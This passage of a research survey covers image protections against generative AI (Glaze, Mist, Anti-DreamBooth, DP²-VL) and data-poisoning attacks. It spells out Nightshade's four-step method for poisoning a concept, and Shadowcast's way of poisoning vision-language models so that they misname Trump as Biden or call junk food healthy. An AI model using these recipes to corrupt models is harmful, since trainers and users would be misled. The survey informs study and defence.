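An unrelated painting could also serve as the target, but the search would then mostly change the image's content in the latent instead of its style. Suppose a latent had only two numbers, one for content and one for style, and the budget allowed a move of 4 units. An unrelated target might differ by 24 units in content and 6 in style. Moving straight towards it would change the style by only 4 × 6/√(24² + 6²), or about 1 unit. If the target had the same content, all 4 units would change the style.

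A real latent has no separate number for style, and nobody has a formula for style that covers both Cubism and watercolour. Rendering the same scene in another style avoids the need for a formula, because the two pictures then differ mostly in style.

Shan's team tested the alternative by adapting Fawkes to the generator's encoder, with a random work by another artist as the target. At the same LPIPS budget, artists judged the protection successful in 41.0% of cases, compared with over 93% for Glaze. Adapted versions of PhotoGuard and LowKey, which has no target, did worse than Fawkes. The test supports the argument about content, but the random targets may have lacked a common style, so some of the gap could come from changes that shifted the images' features in different directions.

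### What artists and an automatic measure found

The evaluation used two surveys, one of 1,156 artists and a longer one of 151 volunteers from that group. The simulated mimic copied the styles of four working artists, who supplied private works, and 195 historical painters. Raters scored the protection for 13 of these artists on a five-point scale, each time comparing four originals with four imitations. "Successful" and "very successful" both counted as success.

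For all 199 artists, the team also used the CLIP model to predict each imitation's genre from a list of 40. By this measure, the protection succeeds if the artist's real genre is not among CLIP's top three predictions.

| Generator and artists copied | Artists' rating, no Glaze | Artists' rating, Glaze | Genre measure, no Glaze | Genre measure, Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, working artists | 4.6% | 94.3% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
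| Stable Diffusion 2.1, historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| DALL·E-mega, working artists | 31.9% | 97.4% | 6.4% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega, historical artists | 29.8% | 96.8% | 5.8% | 97.1% |

The columns without Glaze are the baseline for the others. DALL·E-mega, an older open generator, often copied styles badly even without Glaze, so Glaze added only about 66 points there, compared with about 89 on Stable Diffusion. The raters also gave unprotected work low ratings, so they weren't simply calling everything a success.

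The artists who rated the imitations may have a stricter standard than customers do. Several said they could tell unprotected imitations from originals on close inspection, but doubted the public would. An imitation that a painter rejects might be good enough for someone who wants a cheap book cover. The ratings also count a badly drawn picture as a success for the protection, even if its style is right. That is reasonable for an artist who wants the mimic to fail, but it means 93% doesn't measure how often the style changed.

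Raising the budget p from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the success rate only slightly, from 93.3% to 96.1%, while the share of artists willing to post the cloaked works fell from over 92% to about a third. The researchers were surprised that a third would accept plainly visible changes, although many artists already posted watermarked or low-resolution copies.

A mimic can also generate many pictures and keep the best. When the team made 100 imitations per prompt with different random starting noise, at least one matched the artist's genre in 4.3% of cases. Those pictures tended to be poor, and over 94% of raters still considered the protection successful.

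### A different encoder, and works already online

Glaze computes its cloaks on an encoder that the mimic may not use. To test whether the cloaks still work in that case, the team computed them on encoders of a different design from the mimic's and had the mimic fine-tune Stable Diffusion. The protection still succeeded in at least 90.2% of ratings, with slightly lower results when the encoders' training data also differed. On Scenario.gg, a commercial service that didn't disclose its method, the success rate was about 92%, compared with 6 or 7% for unprotected works.

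These figures are far better than those for poisoned classifiers, which often fell below 10% on unfamiliar networks. Part of the reason is probably that a poison that moves the target almost to the boundary still fails, whereas a generator has no boundary between styles. Shan and his co-authors argue that any shift in the latents shows up in the output, often as an awkward blend of two styles.

The same reasoning applies to works the artist posted before using Glaze. If cloaks move an artist's style by 4 units and only a quarter of the training pictures have them, a generator that learns the average is off by 1 unit. A face classifier might still give the right name at that distance, but the generator's pictures are all slightly wrong. In the survey, 87.2% of ratings counted as successful protection when a quarter of the works were cloaked. Fawkes lost most of its protection when a much smaller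 share of the pictures was unaltered.

Cloaking even a quarter of an artist's online work takes time. Over 40% of the artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their existing total each year. An artist who adds exactly a quarter and cloaks all of it would have a fifth of her work protected after a year. A mimic who has saved her older pictures can also leave out the new ones, and the paper acknowledges that this makes established artists hard to protect.

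### PhotoGuard: a grey target against editing

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which acts on the same encoder but is meant to stop people from editing a photograph with a generator. Its encoder attack solves the general collision problem with a plain grey picture as the target, and limits the change to each pixel value.

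Editing a photograph involves no training. The editor gives the photograph to a trained generator with a prompt such as "two men in a wedding". The generator encodes the photograph and works from the latent, so a latent close to that of a grey picture gives it little to use. The protection works on a single photograph, whether or not the owner's other pictures move in the same direction.

The researchers made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the results for protected and unprotected photographs using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. Edits of photographs with random noise scored 0.75, and edits of protected photographs scored 0.58. The protection therefore changed the edits more than random noise did, but the generator still followed the prompt. In the wedding example, it drew two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

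A stronger version, the diffusion attack, makes the output of the whole generator resemble the target. It lowered the score to 0.50 and removed the wedding suits. Computing the attack requires gradients through repeated denoising, which took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor had, so the researchers used only a few denoising steps.

### Mist: the target changes the result

Liang and Wu's tool, Mist, combines a collision in the encoder with an attempt to raise the denoiser's training error. A user can turn on either part alone. Using only the collision, the researchers compared four target pictures for protecting Van Gogh's paintings from a mimic who used DreamBooth. Mist could change each pixel value by up to 17 levels out of 255.

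The table gives two automatic measures, FID and precision. FID measures the distance between the imitations and the source paintings as groups, so higher is better for the artist. Precision is roughly the share of imitations that fall within the range of the source paintings, so lower is better. In the last two columns, the mimic first cropped the protected pictures and enlarged them again.

| Target picture | FID | Precision | FID after cropping | Precision after cropping |
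|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 274 | 0.88 | 280 | 0.88 |
| Plain black | 326 | 0.28 | 308 | 0.84 |
| Photograph of sculpture | 380 | 0.02 | 336 | 0.44 |
| Photograph of a building | 498 | 0.00 | 321 | 0.58 |
| Repeated "MIST" lettering | 393 | 0.26 | 354 | 0.58 |

Black was clearly the worst target, and cropping removed almost all of its effect on precision. Liang and Wu suggest that a blank picture contains nothing specific to implant in the latents. They recommend targets with high contrast and sharp edges, but their results only partly support this. The sculpture, which they classify as low-contrast, did about as well as the lettering on FID and much better on precision. The experiment shows that the choice of target matters, but four targets and one painter are too few to establish a rule for choosing one.

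Mist's targets are also unrelated to the protected painting. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for Glaze's matching scenes, because the two tools are designed to make imitations fail in different ways. Mist succeeds if the imitations are covered in artifacts from the target, while Glaze is meant to produce a coherent picture in the wrong style, using changes to the original that artists will tolerate. These studies did not compare the two kinds of target with equally visible changes.

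*Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025) also identifies a weakness in Mist, which matches latents position by position through a shallow encoder and so has a limited effect on what the picture shows as a whole. The paper proposes steering the fine-tuning itself, so that training on the protected pictures follows the same course as training on the target. This aim resembles that of gradient matching against classifiers.

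### Anti-DreamBooth: raising the error without a target

An owner can also protect her pictures without a target by making them as hard as possible for the denoiser to learn. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to protect people from fake photographs of themselves. It maximises the denoiser's training error, so Zhang and colleagues' survey lists it among error-based protections.

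The error depends on weights that the mimic's training will change, so Anti-DreamBooth simulates that training. It fine-tunes a copy of a surrogate generator on clean photographs, alters the photographs to raise the copy's error, fine-tunes the surrogate on the altered versions, and repeats the cycle. This requires running and training the denoiser, whereas the collision step in Glaze needs only the encoder.

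In tests on 50 people from VGGFace2, with four photographs each, the share of generated pictures with no detectable face rose from 7% to 63%. An identity score, which is higher when the generated face matches the real person, fell from 0.63 to 0.33.

Le and co-authors also tried adding a target, because they suspected that untargeted changes to different photographs might cancel out. This gave almost no protection. Only 7% of pictures had no detectable face, the same as without any defence, and the identity score was 0.57. Choosing the target by Glaze's percentile rule didn't help much on a second dataset. But their method pulled the denoiser's output towards the target instead of making the latents collide in the encoder, as Glaze does, so the failure is evidence only against their way of using a target.

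Liang and Wu's experiments compare the two principles more directly, since Mist can run either part alone. Which worked better depended on how the mimic fine-tuned the model. The table shows precision, with the figures for cropping in brackets.

| Mimic's method | No protection | Collision in the encoder | Raising the training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.88 (0.88) | 0.26 (0.58) | 0.38 (0.96) |
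| Textual Inversion | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.04 (0.72) | 0.02 (0.18) |

Textual Inversion doesn't change the denoiser's weights, so image changes that the owner computed to raise the denoiser's error work well against it. DreamBooth changes those weights but not the encoder, which gives feature collision an advantage over raising the error. Anti-DreamBooth simulates training to try to overcome this disadvantage of raising the error, but the error-raising part of Mist doesn't.

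Anti-DreamBooth's protection weakens quickly when some of the pictures are unprotected. With two clean photographs among the four, 29% of generated pictures had no detectable face, and with three the figure was 8%, about the same as with no protection. Glaze kept its high ratings with the same share of clean pictures, but the studies measured different things. An artist can reject a slightly altered style, while a face detector can still find a slightly altered face.

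### Targets and newer generators

In November 2026, Kang, Park and colleagues published *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, which tests six protections, not including Glaze, at nine strengths on 300 artworks. The main score compares the style of imitations with that of the original work. It is 0 if the imitation is as close as one made from an unprotected picture, and 1 if it is no closer than what the generator produced before fine-tuning. Five raters helped set a passing score, at which about half of the imitations had lost the style or become unusable.

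ACE and AdvDM passed most often on this measure. ACE pulls the denoiser's prediction towards a target, while AdvDM raises the training error without using a target, so neither approach has a general advantage in this ranking. ACE's success also shows that using a target in the denoiser can work, despite the poor results in *Anti-DreamBooth*.

The success of protection depended heavily on the artwork. When the researchers used the same method and strength for every picture, with a moderate average level of visible change, 17.8% of the artworks failed to reach the passing score. Among the hardest quarter, 48.4% failed. Works with complex texture were harder to protect, and so was a collection with many flat designs and modern digital pieces. When the researchers used a short trial to choose the method and strength for each work, the overall failure rate fell to 3.8% at the same average visibility.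 Even if a tool protects 80 or 90% of works, an artist can't tell from that figure whether it will protect hers.

All of this concerns Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022. Newer generators such as Flux and Qwen-Image use a different kind of network as the denoiser, and many learn from a different training signal. Kang's team describes protection for them as at an early stage and expects changes computed on the older models to transfer poorly. The few existing studies mostly aim to disrupt how an editing model processes its input image. *MIRAGE* (2026) adds that most of the strongest editing models are available only as online services, so an image's owner can't access the encoder needed to compute a collision. It is not yet known whether using a target helps against mimicry on these systems.

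Glaze is still available. Its home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2 for Windows and links to a web version called WebGlaze. The page gives no release date, but version 2.2 supports NVIDIA's 50-series graphics cards, which first went on sale in January 2025. According to the page, version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack. The page gives no success rate against current generators. The 93% from 2023 applies to the original version, tested on generators of that time.

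## Corrupting what a caption teaches

Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the same laboratory, use feature collision against image generators, which learn from captions rather than class labels. Glaze changes what a generator learns from one artist's name, while Nightshade changes what it learns from an ordinary word such as "dog", which affects everyone who uses that word in a prompt.

A caption serves as a looser kind of label. A classifier picks from a fixed set of classes, such as "frog", whereas a generator uses a text encoder, a network that turns the caption into numbers. Training links those numbers to the picture's latent. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers, so what the model learns about "dog" also affects "puppy". Suppose a picture of a dog has the caption "a dog on a beach" but a latent that resembles a cat's. A person checking the pair would approve it because the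 caption matches the picture, but training on it teaches the generator to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

### How Nightshade makes a poison

In the method that Shan and colleagues published in 2023, the image owner takes four steps:

1. Choose a concept to corrupt, such as "dog", and an unrelated one to put in its place, such as "cat".
2. Collect captioned pictures of dogs, keeping those whose captions are closest in meaning to the word "dog".
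3. Ask an image generator for "a photo of a cat" to get clear examples, called anchor images.
4. Alter each dog picture until its latent is close to that of an anchor image, and publish it with its original caption.

The last step has almost the same objective as Glaze, but uses the anchor image instead of the restyled copy and a visual budget of 0.07. The owner computes the change using the image encoder of a generator she can run. The developers warn that the changes are more visible on artworks with flat colours and smooth backgrounds (MediaNama, 2024).

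Glaze uses a target with the same scene because it is meant to change only the style. Nightshade is meant to change the subject, so its anchor can be a completely different picture. Generated anchors work better than cat photographs from the web because they are more like one another. A web photograph might show a small cat on a large sofa, and a collision with it would mostly teach the model that dogs look like sofas. A generator asked for a plain photo of a cat usually returns a typical one that fills the frame, so a hundred poisons made this way all teach the model the same mistake.

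The tool that artists download also tries to alter all users' pictures of the same subject in the same direction. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the program suggests a single word for a picture's main subject, which the artist can correct. If it makes one artist's cars resemble cows, it should do the same to everyone else's. The guide also advises putting the word in the caption, in the alt text (the description that a web page attaches to a picture) or somewhere nearby, since a scraper may not otherwise connect it with the picture.

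### Why a hundred pictures can matter

Even in a dataset of hundreds of millions of pictures, few concern any particular subject. Shan and his co-authors counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million pictures, and found that more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000 pictures. They call this concept sparsity. Someone who wants to corrupt what a model learns about one word competes only with the pictures that have that word in their captions, so one person may be able to do it even in a dataset this large.

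Sparsity explains only part of the effect, since 100 poisons among 240,000 clean pictures would still be a tiny share. The rest comes from each poison affecting training more strongly than a clean picture does. Clean pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, and many captions mention the dog only in passing. A generator that already draws dogs well makes small errors on them, so they barely change its weights. Each poison causes a large error, and these errors are similar, so their effects add up.

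The researchers tested this on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures and continued training three existing ones (Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 pictures plus the poisons. They attacked 121 objects and art styles and counted an attack as successful if CLIP labeled the subject of a generated picture as something other than the word in the prompt. People also judged samples of the pictures.

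About 100 poisons were enough on all four models. The team also tried pairing ordinary cat pictures with dog captions, a mismatch any reviewer would notice. This took 750 pictures to succeed 85% of the time on the three pretrained models. Real cat pictures already have the features of a cat, so Nightshade must need fewer pictures because it chooses clear captions and consistent anchors, not because of the collision itself.

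The effect grows with the number of poisoned samples. TheBlaze's *Data poisoning tool allows artists to corrupt AI models* describes dogs with too many limbs and cartoon-like faces after 50 samples, and animals resembling cats after 300.

### Related words and many words at once

Poisoning one word also damages related concepts. Shan's team sorted 2,000 concepts by how far their text encodings were from the poisoned word's, and measured how often each concept failed.

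| Distance from the poisoned word | Concepts in this range, on average | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". Poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts for a dragon and for a painting by the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan, though neither contained the poisoned words. A user therefore can't easily avoid the damage by using a synonym. The low rates in the last row probably reflect ordinary mistakes by the generator or CLIP, so most of the vocabulary was unaffected.

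Poisoning many concepts at once damages the whole model. The next table shows SDXL's overall quality as the number of poisoned concepts rises. The alignment score (higher is better) measures how well pictures fit their prompts, and FID (lower is better) measures how far the generated pictures as a group are from real ones.

| Generator | Alignment | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no poisons | 0.33 | 15.0 |
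| SDXL, 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL, 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL, 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, a much older generator | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL did worse than AttnGAN, and with 500 it was hardly better than noise. The team attributes this to a moderate number of attacks, but at 100 poisoned pictures per concept, 500 concepts require 50,000 pictures, half the number of clean ones used in the additional training. The experiment shows that damage to separate words adds up, but it is weak evidence about whether scattered artists could ruin a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

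### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, a connector converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers who adapt such a model usually freeze the vision encoder, so a collision computed on it lasts through training.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, used feature collision to make a model misdescribe pictures. In one test, they wanted it to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They took pictures of Biden, wrote truthful descriptions that named him, and altered the pictures until their features matched those of Trump pictures. Training then linked Trump's features with the word "Biden".

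Shadowcast and Nightshade use the visible picture in opposite ways because Shadowcast targets models that turn pictures into text, while Nightshade targets models that turn text into pictures.

| | Nightshade | Shadowcast |
|---|---|---|
| The picture and its caption show | The subject that will go wrong (a dog) | The wrong answer (Biden) |
| The features imitate | The wrong result (a cat) | The subject that will go wrong (Trump) |
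| After training | The prompt "dog" produces a cat | A picture of Trump produces the name "Biden" |

Shadowcast is therefore closer to the original attack on classifiers, in which the poisons imitate the image that should be misclassified. It also uses the same objective, and changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. But Xu's team wanted the model to be wrong about all pictures of Trump, so they matched each Biden picture with a different Trump picture and tested the model on 200 new Trump pictures.

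The descriptions also need to state the intended idea clearly. An accurate description of a man in a suit at a podium doesn't teach the model being trained to output "Biden". The team therefore had a vision-language model describe each picture, then had a language model rewrite the description to make the intended idea explicit.

The paper tests two kinds of attack. A Label Attack makes the model give a subject the wrong name, confusing Trump with Biden, or a car's engine warning light with its low-fuel light. A Persuasion Attack makes the model describe a subject misleadingly, for example by calling junk food nutritious or video games good for children's physical health. For the food test, the poisons were pictures of healthy meals, altered to have the features of hamburgers and chips, with captions that accurately praised the meals' vitamins and fibre.

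The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on 3,500 clean pictures with descriptions. Thirty poisons, under 1% of the total, were enough for both Label Attacks to succeed more than 60% of the time. With 50 poisons, the model identified Trump as Biden in over 95% of tests and confused the warning lights in over 80%. Its scores on two general benchmarks stayed about the same.

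Success at persuasion is harder to interpret. Even without poisons, LLaVA-1.5 described the video games as healthy in about half of the tests, so success rates on that task have to be compared with that baseline. Some published answers also seem to result from misidentifying the picture rather than from persuasion. Given a picture of a hamburger and chips, a poisoned model generated praise for the "fresh vegetables, including broccoli", which weren't in the picture. In a video game example, however, the model recognised the game and generated an argument that it improved hand-eye coordination. Human raters found the answers coherent, and the only decline was a slight one in their relevance to the food pictures.

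Poisons computed on two other vision-language models, with different vision encoders, were less effective on LLaVA-1.5 but generally still worked, and did so more reliably as more were used. The junk food attack computed on one of the two models was the exception. Xu and colleagues did not test any defence designed to find or neutralise the poisons. They note that the filters and adversarial training developed for classifiers would need adapting, and that adversarial training would take a lot of computation for models this large.

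### Protecting private photographs

The same method can stop a vision-language model from learning who someone is. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who collects a woman's photographs from social media, writes descriptions that include her name, and fine-tunes a model on them. Anyone can then show the model a new photograph of her and find out who she is. The descriptions can also teach the model who her partner is or which car she owns.

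DP²-VL uses the photograph's own feature vector with every sign reversed as its target, rather than the features of a stranger or any other picture. If a photograph's vector is (4, 1), the target points towards (−4, −1). The method measures the angle between vectors and ignores their length, so the reversed vector is as far from the original as possible. The owner doesn't need labels or an outside picture, and doesn't have to decide which subject is different enough.

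The objective contains one term that pushes the features away from the original and another that pulls them towards the reversed vector. The two terms do almost the same thing, since both reduce the cosine between the new features and the original ones. DP²-VL is therefore closer to pushing than its use of a target suggests. But it avoids the scattering that can make pushes cancel out, because photographs that start close together get targets that are close together. If another photograph of the woman is at (4, −1), its target points towards (−4, 1), so both photographs move to the left and their average moves from (4, 0) towards (−4, 0).

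The researchers tested seven situations, from single portraits to family and work relationships, with ten people in each and about 25 pictures per person. The person misusing the photographs also had synthetic pictures of the same people. The table shows how often a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 identified someone in a portrait. A brief prompt asks only for a description of the picture, while a complex one asks about the person.

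| Share of training pictures protected | Brief prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| All | 2.1% | 7.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from protecting the last fifth of a person's pictures. A woman who protects four out of five is still identified about half the time in response to a neutral request for a description, so a few unprotected photographs posted by friends could remove most of the protection. Miao and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

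The protection also worked on two other vision-language models, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, with leaks of 3.1% and 5.2% for brief prompts. These tests show that the method suits several designs, but the team computed the changes separately for each model. A photograph's owner has to choose one set before she knows which model someone will fine-tune, and the paper doesn't report how well changes computed for one of the three models protect against another.

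### When the trainer rewrites the captions

Nightshade's advice about alt text assumes that the trainer uses the text found with a picture, but many trainers no longer do. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of image generators and found that every documented model since DALL·E 3 had used a vision-language model to write its training captions.

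Rewriting captions corrects a cat picture labelled "dog", because the new caption will mention a cat. It does much less against Nightshade, whose captions are already truthful. If the captioning model has a different vision encoder from the generator, it will probably still recognise the dog and write "dog", so the misleading latent stays paired with that word. Shan and colleagues tested rewriting and found that it had limited effect on their attack. The artist does lose some control, since the new caption may emphasise something other than the word she chose.

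Wu's team, which includes several of Nightshade's makers, altered pictures so that a captioning model wrote false captions for them, which the trainer then paired with the pictures. The attack no longer has to fool the generator's own encoder, because the picture's features are correct and only the caption is wrong. On average, 125 such pictures corrupted a concept with 95% success. The false caption also makes the poison easier to detect. A filter that used CLIP to compare each picture with its caption removed all of these poisons, along with 5% of the clean pictures, although Wu and colleagues also designed an attack that takes the filter into account.

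That filter is less useful against Nightshade, because its captions are truthful and match the pictures unless the pictures also fool CLIP. Trainers can also discard the pictures that cause the largest training errors. In Nightshade's tests, this removed about 73% of the poisons and 10% of the clean pictures, but lowered the attack's success by less than five percentage points. The clean pictures it removes include unusual ones, which a generator needs to learn rare subjects. Tools built to detect or remove Nightshade's changes are a more direct threat.

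### From laboratory tests to commercial models

Most of the evidence comes from continued training, where the attacker competes with fewer clean examples. If a word appears in 0.04% of captions, a random set of 100,000 pictures contains about 40 clean examples, so 100 poisons outnumber them. The model saw many more clean examples in its earlier training, but it no longer trains on them. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) likewise describes poisoning attacks on image generators as mainly limited to fine-tuning.

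Nightshade's one test on a generator trained from scratch shows that the attack can work without fine-tuning. The training data had an average of 2,260 clean pictures for each attacked concept, so 100 poisons equaled about 4% of that number. If the attack needs the same ratio in larger datasets, a concept with 240,000 clean pictures would require more than 10,000 poisons. The true number could be lower, because larger datasets may add many clean pictures that teach the model little, but nobody has tested Nightshade on a generator trained from scratch at that scale.

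A test on a different kind of model suggests that a large dataset alone is not much protection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) trained an open version of CLIP on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures whose web domains an attacker could have bought, leaving the captions unchanged. The poisons made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model gave a chosen image the intended wrong label in 60% of cases. But the attack targeted single images, not a whole concept, and CLIP doesn't generate pictures.

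The poisoner also doesn't know which encoder the trainer will use. When Shan and his co-authors computed poisons on one of their four generators and trained a different one on those poisons, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time. Those generators all date from 2023 or earlier, and some share parts of their design, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

None of these studies documents a deployed commercial generator that lost a concept because of Nightshade. The news on Shan and colleagues' home page for their tools covers software releases and an award, but no such case. This is weak evidence that Nightshade has had no effect, because companies rarely disclose their training data and an outsider can't tell why a generator draws a strange dog. Wu's team fooled commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft with over 73% success, but they did so by giving altered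 pictures to trained models, not by corrupting the training.

### Raising the price of unlicensed data

In a statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), Nightshade's makers say they want to add a small cost to every picture that someone scrapes and trains on without permission, until buying a licence becomes a reasonable alternative. They say they don't want to break models. Ben Zhao, one of the researchers, told UChicago News' *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy* that the tool should give "a little bit of teeth" to copyright.

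Nightshade can serve this purpose without ruining a model, as long as it makes scraped pictures risky enough that a careful trainer pays to check them. The user guide advises artists not to mark their pictures as poisoned, because trainers would then filter them out. This advice follows from the aim of imposing a cost on people who take the pictures. An artist who only wanted to keep her work out of a dataset might be glad to have it filtered out.

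The objection is that the program can't check who is using it or why. DailyAI reports that some critics compare it to a cyberattack. Shawn Shan, the lead author, discussed possible misuse, including for advertising, in an interview for The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023). A car maker, for example, could publish pictures that teach a generator to draw the company's own car whenever someone asks for a car. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) shows a potentially more harmful misuse, in which poisoning makes a generator produce unsafe pictures from harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The damage also spread to similar prompts that the attacker hadn't chosen, which makes the attack easier to notice.

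According to TheBlaze, Zhao answers that it would be difficult for someone to do real damage to large models trained on billions of samples. That makes a lone saboteur less worrying, but it also weakens the case for the deterrent, since a trainer has little reason to buy licences if the attack can't hurt its model. The deterrent could still work, even if sabotage by one person is difficult, because thousands of artists using the same tool might together do enough damage. However, the published attack needs only about 100 pictures per word, which one person could produce. If that result holds for commercial models, the deterrent is strong, but the risk of sabotage is also high.

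## Testing whether a protection survives removal

An owner has to choose a protective change before she publishes a picture, and she can't revise the copies that other people save. Because the trainer acts later, he can try several ways of purifying the picture (processing it to weaken the change) and keep the one that works best, or store the files until a better tool appears. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, stress that the owner has only one chance. Radiya-Dixit's team made the same argument about face cloaks.

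Let V(δ, R) be the protection that remains when the owner has made the change δ and the trainer uses the method R, which may be a way of purifying the picture, a different network or both. The trainer picks the R that leaves the least protection, so the most that the owner can guarantee is

max over δ of min over R: V(δ, R)

New methods appear over time and old ones remain available, so this minimum can fall but never rise for a published picture. A success rate measured in 2023 is therefore at best an upper limit on the same file's protection today. This reasoning applies to trainers who look for the best method, and many may not bother.

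### Why an invisible change can be removed

A protection has to be hard to see, so the trainer can remove it without losing much that he wants from the picture. He can do this without knowing the change δ if he has a process R for which R(x + δ) is close to R(x) and R(x) still looks like x. An image generator can serve as R because it redraws the picture without the fine protective pattern, much as diffusion models clean poisoned training sets.

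Protection can also leave a measurable trace. A generator's decoder normally turns a picture's latent back into almost the same picture, but a distorted latent decodes into a different one. In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between face photographs and their decoded versions with LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Glaze uses. It was 0.032 for unprotected photographs and 0.119 for those protected with AdvDM. A trainer can compute this difference without the unprotected original and use it to guide a repair.

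Purification redraws the picture, so it can also replace real detail that people barely notice, such as the grain of a canvas. Whether a protection survives therefore depends on how the trainer's results after purification compare with results from unprotected pictures.

### Human judgements of copied styles

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for five historical and five contemporary artists. They tested Glaze and Mist, which use a target, and Anti-DreamBooth, which doesn't. For each artist, they protected 18 works, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and generated pictures from ten prompts. They then repeated the process with four kinds of purification.

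Raters hired online saw each result beside a picture from a generator trained on the unprotected works. Five people judged each pair. The table shows how often they preferred the style of the picture made from protected works. A score of 50% means the protection had no effect on the raters' choice, and 0% means they always preferred the picture made from unprotected works.

| Treatment of the protected works | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
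|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 19.4% | 21.8% |
| Random noise | 35.4% | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Repair guided by the generator's encoder | 27.8% | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| Redrawing by a generator | 37.6% | 37.4% | 31.0% |
| Noise, then enlargement by a generator | 41.6% | 44.2% | 44.0% |
| Best of the four for each picture | 51.2% | 53.4% | 52.4% |

Adding noise and then enlarging the image, which the team calls noisy upscaling, removed most of the protection whether or not the tool used a target. A little protection remained, since all three rates are below 50%. The last row overstates the forger's success, because the team picked the best method after seeing the votes and compared it with a single picture from unprotected works. If raters had chosen at random, the best of four would have won about 72% of the votes. A real forger can also generate several versions and pick the best, but he could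 do the same with unprotected works.

Glaze was weak even without purification. Its original evaluation implied a preference rate of at most 10%, but Hönig's team measured about 30% for style and 22% for quality. They attribute the gap mainly to differences in fine-tuning. They used a standard public fine-tuning program, while the one they received from Glaze's makers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper stated version 2.1. A forger chooses his own program, so a protection that depends on which one he uses is fragile even if nobody tries to remove it.

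With Glaze and noisy upscaling, the preference rate for style also varied between artists, from 30% to 58%. Purification worked least well for artists whose style the generator copied poorly even from unprotected works. The raters were not artists, because most artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. These raters may have been less strict than the artists who rated imitations for Glaze.

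### Glaze's updates and the case for imperfect protection

Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), who made Glaze, objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that IMPRESS, an earlier purification method, had little effect for artists whose work the generator didn't already know. This objection doesn't hold for noisy upscaling, which scored 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

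Hönig's team shared their results with Glaze's makers before publication, and the makers responded with version 2.1. In a note on the Glaze website, the makers confirm that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They argue that it also discards part of the original art, damaging faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures most. Flat, smooth styles are easier to purify. The makers first tested their own version of the attack, and later added that the researchers' code produced better pictures.

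Hönig's team found that noisy upscaling still allowed almost perfect copies with version 2.0, but they tested only one artist, who draws in a cartoon style. The makers consider this type of work the most vulnerable, so the result is weak evidence about textured paintings. For version 2.1, the makers show sample pictures but give no success rate. *GLEAN* (2024) presents a purification method trained on pictures from that version and reports promising results.

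Glaze's makers also reject the idea that an imperfect protection is worse than none. They compare it to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers keep finding ways around them. The comparison works for pictures an artist hasn't published yet, but less well for published ones, because an updated virus scanner protects the same computer, while an updated Glaze can't change copies a forger already has.

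Hönig and colleagues worry that Glaze gives artists false confidence, as Radiya-Dixit's team worried about Fawkes and its users. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what an artist would do without Glaze. If she would publish anyway, she loses some time and image quality by using it, but any obstacle to copying is a gain. If she would have kept the work private, a protection that fails leaves her worse off. Neither team measured how artists behave. Glaze's makers warn users on an information page that the tool is not a permanent solution and does little for styles that generators have already learned.

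### LightShed: learning what a tool adds

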